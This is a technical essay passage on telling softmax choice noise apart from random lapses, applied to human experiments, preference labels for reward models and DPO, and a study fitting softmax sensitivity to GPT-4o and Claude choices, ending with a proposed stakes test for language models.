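Lapses could have hidden part of the effect, because the model had no lapse term. They are unlikely to be the main reason, since people responded strongly to differences in win probability at both reward levels. For a choice between options believed to win 80% and 20% of the time, the fitted error rates at the two reward levels are 4.7% and 3.3%, so lapses were probably too rare to keep the error rate on the harder choice near 30%. Rescaling predicts this pattern, in which choices depend on value within each reward level but hardly change between levels. The researchers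 also ran all 15 blocks of each type together, which gave people time to adapt.

The error rate could stay constant if the subjective value of points levelled off steeply, but 100 points would then have to be worth only about 1.13 times as much as 20. People seemed to forget past outcomes a little more slowly in the high-reward blocks, so the larger prize probably had some effect on motivation.

### Heavy-tailed and variable noise

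Softmax choice implies that very large mistakes of valuation are extremely rare. If an agent occasionally misjudges a payoff by a huge amount, its errors disappear much more slowly. The heavy-tailed agent in the table has noise with a Cauchy distribution, which looks roughly like a normal curve near the centre but has far more extreme values:

P(error) = 1/2 − arctan(kΔV/s)/π

The spread of the noise, s, is 1.31 points. At high stakes, the error rate only halves each time the stake doubles. It is 5.2% at k = 8, almost the same as the mixed agent's, but falls to 1.3% at k = 32.

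Variation in β has much the same effect. In the last row of the table, each trial's inverse temperature β is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.12. The agent's remaining errors at high stakes come mostly from trials with a very low β. Pooling data from people whose β values follow this distribution produces the same curve, unless the analyst allows for the differences.

A lapse is a trial on which β is exactly 0. At a difference of 8 points, a trial with β = 0.01 is almost indistinguishable from a lapse, since the agent errs 48% of the time rather than 50%. Only much larger payoff differences can separate the two, so an agent with many such trials may be practically indistinguishable from one that lapses at any stake the experimenter can afford.

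Extending the range of stakes can therefore distinguish the two agents. With 400 trials each at k = 8 and k = 32, the heavy-tailed agent's error rate is expected to fall from 5.2% to 1.3%, a drop of about three standard errors, while the mixed agent's would stay at 5.0%.

### A second objective

An agent may also choose a lower payoff on purpose. A participant might occasionally press the blue button because they like blue, or pick the option that pays another person more. If the agent follows such a preference on a fixed share of trials regardless of the payoffs, raising the stakes won't make these choices less common.

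With two options, an agent that sometimes pursues a second objective can make choices that look just like lapses. If it pursues that objective on 5% of trials, and the objective always favours the lower-paying option, the error floor is 5%. Uniform lapses with ε = 0.10 give the same floor.

A third option helps distinguish lapses from a preference for one of the worse options. Suppose one option pays 24 points and the other two pay 8 each, so that an agent with β = 1 makes practically no softmax errors. If the agent makes 40 errors, a 20–20 split between the two worse options suggests lapses, while a 38–2 split suggests that the agent wants something the more frequently chosen one offers. Under uniform lapses, a split at least as uneven as 38–2 would occur about once in 670 million experiments.

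The uneven split rules out uniform lapses but not biased ones. *Adaptive Choice Biases in Mice and Humans* describes repeated responses to one side, and notes that experimenters randomise the rewarded side so that a side bias produces only chance performance. When the three options change places at random, the analyst can count errors by position as well as by option. If 38 of the 40 errors are on the left-hand key, biased lapses are the better explanation.

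Errors that favour one option wherever it appears on the screen could still come from inattention, for example if its bright colour attracts the eye. The experimenter can give the colour to another option and see whether the errors shift to that option. If they do, the colour matters, but choices alone may not show whether the agent likes the colour or merely responds to it when distracted. Asking people why they chose the option can help, though their explanations may be unreliable.

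An even split of errors between two options also doesn't rule out a preference for one of them. With 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for either option's share runs from about 34% to 66%, so up to a third of the errors could come from such a preference. An even split could also come from two objectives that favor different options and cause about the same number of errors.

When the two worse options pay the same, softmax errors divide evenly between them, as lapses do. If people rescale values, the errors can divide almost evenly even when one of these options pays less than the other. In Bavard and Palminteri (2023), *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, people learned about sets of two or three options. When they later chose between options from different sets, they picked the middle option of a set of three about as rarely as the lowest one,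 as if it were worth little more.

If an agent rescales the three payoffs at every stake to 1, 0.1 and 0, then chooses by softmax with β = 3, it errs in about 10% of choices at every stake. Of 40 errors, about 23 would go to the middle option and 17 to the lowest, which is too close to the even split expected from lapses to tell the two apart. The experimenter should therefore vary the payoff ratio within the top stake before treating an even split as evidence of lapsing.

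## Applying the test to human preference labels and language models

Developers often train AI systems on human comparisons. A person sees two clips of a simulated robot, or two answers from a language model, and says which is better. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns from many such labels to give higher scores to the options people prefer, and the system then learns behaviour that earns high scores. A labeller may misjudge a close pair, as a softmax agent would, or lapse and press the wrong key on an obvious one.

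### A softmax over two predicted rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train programs that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors compared clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds over an average comparison. The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip and adds these up. If d is the predicted total for the higher-scoring clip minus the total for the other, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the lower-scoring clip is

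P(contradicting label) = 1/(1 + exp(d))

This is the two-option softmax formula with d in place of βΔV. It needs no separate β, because changing β would have the same effect on the label probabilities as changing the unit of reward. The formula is also called the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in a similar way. Training adjusts the network to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the labels. A label of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each clip. Labellers can also say they can't compare a pair, which removes it from the data.

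Christiano and colleagues then modified the formula. They assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers uniformly at random, which gives

P(contradicting label) = 0.05 + 0.9/(1 + exp(d))

The 2017 paper uses the combined rule with ε = 0.10. Its researchers reasoned that human error does not fall to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the 2017 paper does not explain how its researchers chose 10%.

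The paper lists the term among several changes that helped in early experiments, but its published ablations, which remove or alter one component at a time, leave the term in place. Those ablations also used labels from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, so removing the term there could not have shown whether it protects against human slips.

### How much one slip changes the reward model

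A training step changes the reward model in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which here is the rate at which the loss grows with d. Suppose the model predicts d = 8 and the labeller picks the other clip. Under pure softmax the loss is ln(1 + exp(8)), and its gradient is

exp(8)/(1 + exp(8)) = 0.9997

With the 10% term, write s for 1/(1 + exp(8)), which is 0.000335. The loss is now −ln(0.05 + 0.9s), and its gradient is

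0.9·s(1 − s)/(0.05 + 0.9s) = 0.000302/0.0503 = 0.006

The slip therefore pushes the predicted difference down with less than a hundredth of the force. The two formulas differ much less on close pairs:

| Predicted difference, d | Gradient, pure softmax | Gradient, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.043 |
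| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.006 |

Labels that agree with the prediction push the other way, but only slightly, because the model already assigns them a high probability. At d = 8, balancing one contradicting label takes about 2,981 agreeing labels under pure softmax and 19 with the 10% term.

If labellers pick the wrong clip in 5% of obvious comparisons, a pure softmax model fits a difference of d = 2.94 between the clips, however large the true difference is. This calculation treats each pair separately. In a real reward model all pairs share one network, so a wrong label on one pair also changes the predictions for others.

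The 10% term also makes the reward model slower to recover when it is confidently wrong. If the model predicts d = 8 in favour of the worse clip, an attentive labeller's correction has the same gradient of 0.006 as a slip would.

The assumed 10% rate of random answers matters too. If labellers answer at random 20% of the time, their error floor is 10%, and the formula treats the extra five percentage points as softmax noise. Predicted differences then can't settle above 2.83. If labellers answer at random only 2% of the time, they make fewer errors on obvious pairs than the formula allows at any d. Training then keeps raising the predicted difference until something else stops it, such as the penalty on large network weights that Christiano and colleagues used.

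The same calculation applies to *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Here d is a scaled measure of how far training has shifted the model's probabilities towards one answer and away from the other. The standard loss is the pure softmax loss, so a label that contradicts a large d again has a gradient near 1.

### Estimating the share of random answers from labels

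Knox and colleagues used their labels to estimate the share of random answers, rather than assuming it was 10%. People learned a game in which a delivery vehicle earns and loses money as it moves around a grid. They then compared pairs of three-move segments. The final data set had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

The researchers scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood on comparisons held out of the fit. Lower is better, and guessing gives 0.693. A model in which people compare the total reward in each segment scored 0.620. One based on *regret*, meaning how far the moves in a segment fall short of the best possible decisions, scored 0.573. A more flexible model that weighted the components of regret separately scored 0.548. Adding a fitted share of random answers left all three scores unchanged to three decimal places.

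This is weak evidence that the labellers never lapsed, because of how Knox and colleagues selected them. They collected data from 143 people and removed 58 who did poorly on a test of the rules. They then removed another 35 who had at least once preferred a segment in which the vehicle hit a sheep. Hitting a sheep carries a large penalty and ends the game, so these comparisons were the closest thing in the study to high-stakes trials. Removing everyone who made this error meant that the remaining data could not contain any examples of it.

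Someone who lapses with ε = 0.10 and sees ten sheep comparisons has a 40% chance of failing this filter. Knox and colleagues took a preference for hitting a sheep as a sign of inattention or poor understanding, and removing people who show it makes sense when the aim is to learn a good reward function. A study of lapses would need to keep those who were attentive but made occasional mistakes.

The remaining comparisons may also have provided little information about the floor. Scores between 0.548 and 0.620 mean that the models gave the recorded answers a typical probability of only 54% to 58%. If most predictions were that close to even, most of the data came from the part of the curve where more lapses and a lower β have nearly the same effect.

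Changing the definition of value improved the predictions much more than adding random answers did. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between definitions with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because only the scrape lowers the reward, yet the researchers suspect that most people would prefer the second.

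A reward model that compares totals would count that preference as an error, and multiplying all the rewards would not remove it. With a lapse term in the formula, training would discount these labels as if they were slips. Asking several people about the same pair can distinguish slips from a wrong definition of value. If most of them contradict a large predicted difference, the definition is probably wrong, because uniform lapses alone would leave contradicting labels in the minority.

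### Simulated labellers

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often test reward learning on simulated labellers whose true reward function they know. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around such "teachers". Its program draws a preference from a softmax rule with inverse temperature β, then reverses it with probability ε. The benchmark's setting of ε = 0.1 therefore gives an error floor of 10%, twice the floor that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

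The program can combine both kinds of noise, but the benchmark evaluates them one at a time. One teacher has β = 1 and never flips an answer, and another starts from the correct answer and flips it 10% of the time. Lee and colleagues trained two learning algorithms with these teachers on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with teachers that gave correct labels and often did poorly with either noisy teacher.

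The results don't show which kind of error does more harm. The softmax teacher's error rate depends on how far apart the segments are, so it may not match the other teacher's 10%. Both algorithms also fitted a pure softmax formula, which has the right form only for the softmax teacher. A more direct test would compare teachers with equal overall error rates, with and without a lapse term in the reward model.

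Lee and colleagues tried *label smoothing*, which replaces each label with a less certain one, such as 95% for the preferred segment and 5% for the other. They found that it did not handle wrong labels effectively. The gradient suggests a reason. Although both methods involve a figure of 5%, a label that contradicts d = 8 still has a gradient of 0.95 under smoothing, compared with 0.006 under the lapse term, so smoothing barely reduces the effect of a slip. Smoothing also limits all large differences, because even labels that agree with the prediction pull d down whenever it exceeds 2.94.

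In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) used the same kind of teacher to simulate crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people. Each simulated person had a β drawn between 0.1 and 10 and an ε between 0 and 0.2. They chose these ranges to give most people an error rate between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% they cite from Brown and colleagues (2019). Many combinations of β and ε produce the same overall error rate, so matching it doesn't show that the mixture of softmax errors and slips is realistic.

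Their method estimates each person's reliability from how the crowd's answers agree, and gives reliable people more weight. It usually produced better agents than a majority vote, especially when people differed widely in accuracy. But a single reliability score does not separate the two kinds of error. Someone who misjudges only close pairs could have the same score as someone who flips answers at random, although the person who flips answers contributes far more of the labels that distort a pure softmax reward model.

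The weighting method assumes that people err independently of one another. Random flips satisfy this assumption, but softmax errors cluster on the same close pairs, because those pairs are hard for everyone.

### A stakes test for human labellers

An experimenter can't multiply the payoffs in a preference label directly, because the labeller receives neither clip's reward, but might lengthen the clips instead. If one robot earns half a point more per second than another, their totals differ by 1 point over two seconds and by 8 points over sixteen. If labellers respond to total reward, doubling the length of both clips doubles the difference, just as doubling the stake does.

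Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip than single frames, which fits this idea. But they note that longer clips also give more context, so labellers may understand them better regardless of the size of the difference. A labeller who judges average quality would see no larger difference in longer clips, and the error rate might then stay constant even without lapses. The experimenter would therefore also need pairs of clips of the same length that differ more in quality per second, such as a robot that walks and one that falls over at once.

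The test should use tasks with a known reward function, as the delivery game did. Using reward differences predicted by a model trained on the same labels would be circular, because slips in those labels change the predictions.

Ordinary training data may contain few pairs that are useful for this test. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, so labellers were unlikely to see pairs where all the models clearly favoured the same option. Adaptive methods in psychophysics also rarely test the asymptote. Researchers could estimate the floor on the error rate directly by mixing in a few hundred obvious pairs at random and keeping the data from labellers who get some of them wrong.

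### Softmax sensitivity in two language models

Language models also make choices, for example when a company uses one to decide which insurance claims need a closer look. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) fits a softmax rule to such choices by two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rule's sensitivity parameter, which Helzner calls α, is an inverse temperature (β) applied to expected utility.

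In the first task, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the second, they chose among gambles on draws from urns, with prizes from $0 to $3 and sometimes unclear odds. Each task had a pool of 30 items, and each choice offered two to four of them. A model first wrote a short assessment of every item and later chose among the assessments. Another program turned the assessments into numbers, which the analysis used to estimate the model's beliefs.

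Helzner repeated both tasks at five sampling temperatures, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude. Each condition had about 300 choices, from 100 problems each presented with the options in three orders. The next table shows how the fitted β changed with sampling temperature.

| | Change in β per unit of sampling temperature | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
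| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

For GPT-4o on the urn task, the typical estimate of β fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. If two gambles differed by 0.02 on the study's utility scale, a model with these values of β would choose the worse one about 10% and 26% of the time, respectively. The estimates still fell with temperature when Helzner changed the prior distribution for β.

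The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed a decline as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner also notes that the study can't rank the two models by rationality, because β depends on the items, the assessments and the rest of the procedure, and supports only comparisons within the same design.

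The softmax rule in this study has no lapse term, so random choices would lower the fitted β, as they did in the pure softmax fit to the mixed agent. GPT-4o's fitted β halved at high temperatures, and part of that drop could be due to the model choosing without regard to value more often. Helzner did not multiply the payoffs, which would have tested this.

The study's checks of fit found no systematic problems in any of the 20 conditions. But they compared overall summaries, such as the average predicted probability of the chosen option, rather than error rates at small and large differences in value, where a lapse would show up. The estimated beliefs could also have absorbed some errors, because the analysis allowed almost any pattern of beliefs across the 30 items. Using visible, fixed payoffs would prevent this.

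### Sampling temperature and inverse temperature

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, a word or part of a word. The sampling software divides these scores by the sampling temperature, T, and applies a softmax. Suppose the model answers with a single token, "A" or "B", and the score for the better option is higher by g. Then

P(error) = 1/(1 + exp(g/T))

If g were proportional to the payoff difference, say g = cΔV, choices would follow softmax with β = c/T, where T is the sampling temperature. Raising T from 0.3 to 1.5 would then cut β to a fifth. On the urn task, GPT-4o's fitted β fell only by about half, from 107 to 52.

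The simple formula also implies that a model with g above zero never errs at T = 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. GPT-4o's fitted β at T = 0 was 110, close to its value at T = 0.3. The prior distribution would keep the estimate finite even for an agent that made no errors, but the small change suggests that token sampling caused few of the errors at low temperatures. The model may have misjudged some items in its assessments, or the order of the options may have influenced its answers. Sampling temperature affected both the assessments and the final choices in this study, so its effect on β can't be attributed to either stage alone.

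Sampling temperature can nevertheless affect the error floor. Like an agent whose valuation levels off, a model whose g levels off at 3 has a floor of 0.2% at T = 0.5, 4.7% at T = 1 and 11.9% at T = 1.5. A researcher who varies the stakes at only one temperature could mistake this floor for lapsing. Repeating the highest stake at several temperatures would distinguish the two, because errors from misreading the prompt should persist at T = 0.

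### How a stakes test on a language model could run

The following design is a proposal, and Helzner did not run it. The experimenter would offer the model pairs of options at stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with each choice in a fresh conversation so that earlier stakes can't influence it. The experimenter would also randomize the order of the options in each pair and state in the prompt that this is the last choice at these payoffs.

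The experimenter should also use many different prompts. At T = 0, a model usually gives the same answer each time to the same prompt, so repeating a prompt adds almost no information. If the error floor is 5%, an estimate from 200 different prompts has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. An estimate from 10 prompts repeated 20 times each has a standard error of about 6.9 points if every repetition gives the same answer. When the software provides token probabilities and the answer is a single token, the experimenter can read the error probability for each prompt without sampling.

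Suitable options are harder to choose for language models than for people. A capable model will probably choose 3 points over 2 every time, so there will be no softmax errors for higher stakes to remove. The experiment can still show that lapses are rare, since ε is below about 3% if the model makes no errors in 200 independent prompts. To measure β as well, the experimenter needs options that are hard to compare, such as gambles whose odds the model has to work out.

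When options are difficult to evaluate, a model can make errors that are mistaken for random lapses because they persist at every stake. Suppose it judges a gamble with a 40% chance of winning to have a 55% chance, and so prefers it to one with a 50% chance of the same prize. Multiplying both prizes by 16 also multiplies the mistaken value, so the model still prefers the worse gamble. These errors recur on the same gambles when the experimenter rewords the prompt, while random lapses spread across all the gambles. Adding a plainly worse third option would provide a further check.

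### When a larger sum changes nothing

People in a stakes experiment earn more money when the stakes are higher. A language model usually receives nothing whether its prompt says "3 points" or "24 points", and the number in the prompt may be the only difference between the two cases. An experiment with stated payoffs therefore measures how the model's choices depend on the stated amounts.

An error rate that stays constant across stakes could therefore mean that the model lapses, or that it ignores the multiplier. The second explanation is especially likely if the prompt lists payoffs of 3 and 2 points and says separately that each point is worth k dollars, because the model can compare the options without using k. Listing the multiplied payoffs avoids this problem but changes the numbers, and a model may find some numbers harder to compare than others. An error rate that falls as the stakes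 rise is also ambiguous, because the model may compare options more carefully when a prompt mentions large sums, perhaps because people wrote more carefully about large sums in its training text.

A separate check can show whether the model uses the multiplier k. Alongside the main trials, the experimenter offers a choice between a fixed 10 points and 3k points, so the fixed option is better at k = 1 and the other is better at k = 8. A model that makes the same choice at both stakes is not acting on k, so its error curve can't distinguish lapses from softmax noise. Passing the check shows that the model uses the stated amount, but not that the amount matters to it in any other way.

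The experimenter could instead use payoffs that affect what the model can do later. In a long task, for example, the model might exchange points for extra searches or attempts that it needs to finish. Multiplying the points would then change its chance of finishing, provided that extra searches or attempts don't quickly become less useful.

One could also multiply the rewards by k in reinforcement learning, where they directly change the model's parameters. But this may have no effect, because rewards are often rescaled before training. Christiano and colleagues, for example, rescaled their predicted rewards to a constant standard deviation. If each stake had its own training run, this rescaling would cancel k, and the trained programs would have the same error rate at every stake whether they lapsed or not. Mixing the stakes within one run, with a single scale for all of them, would preserve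 the differences between them.
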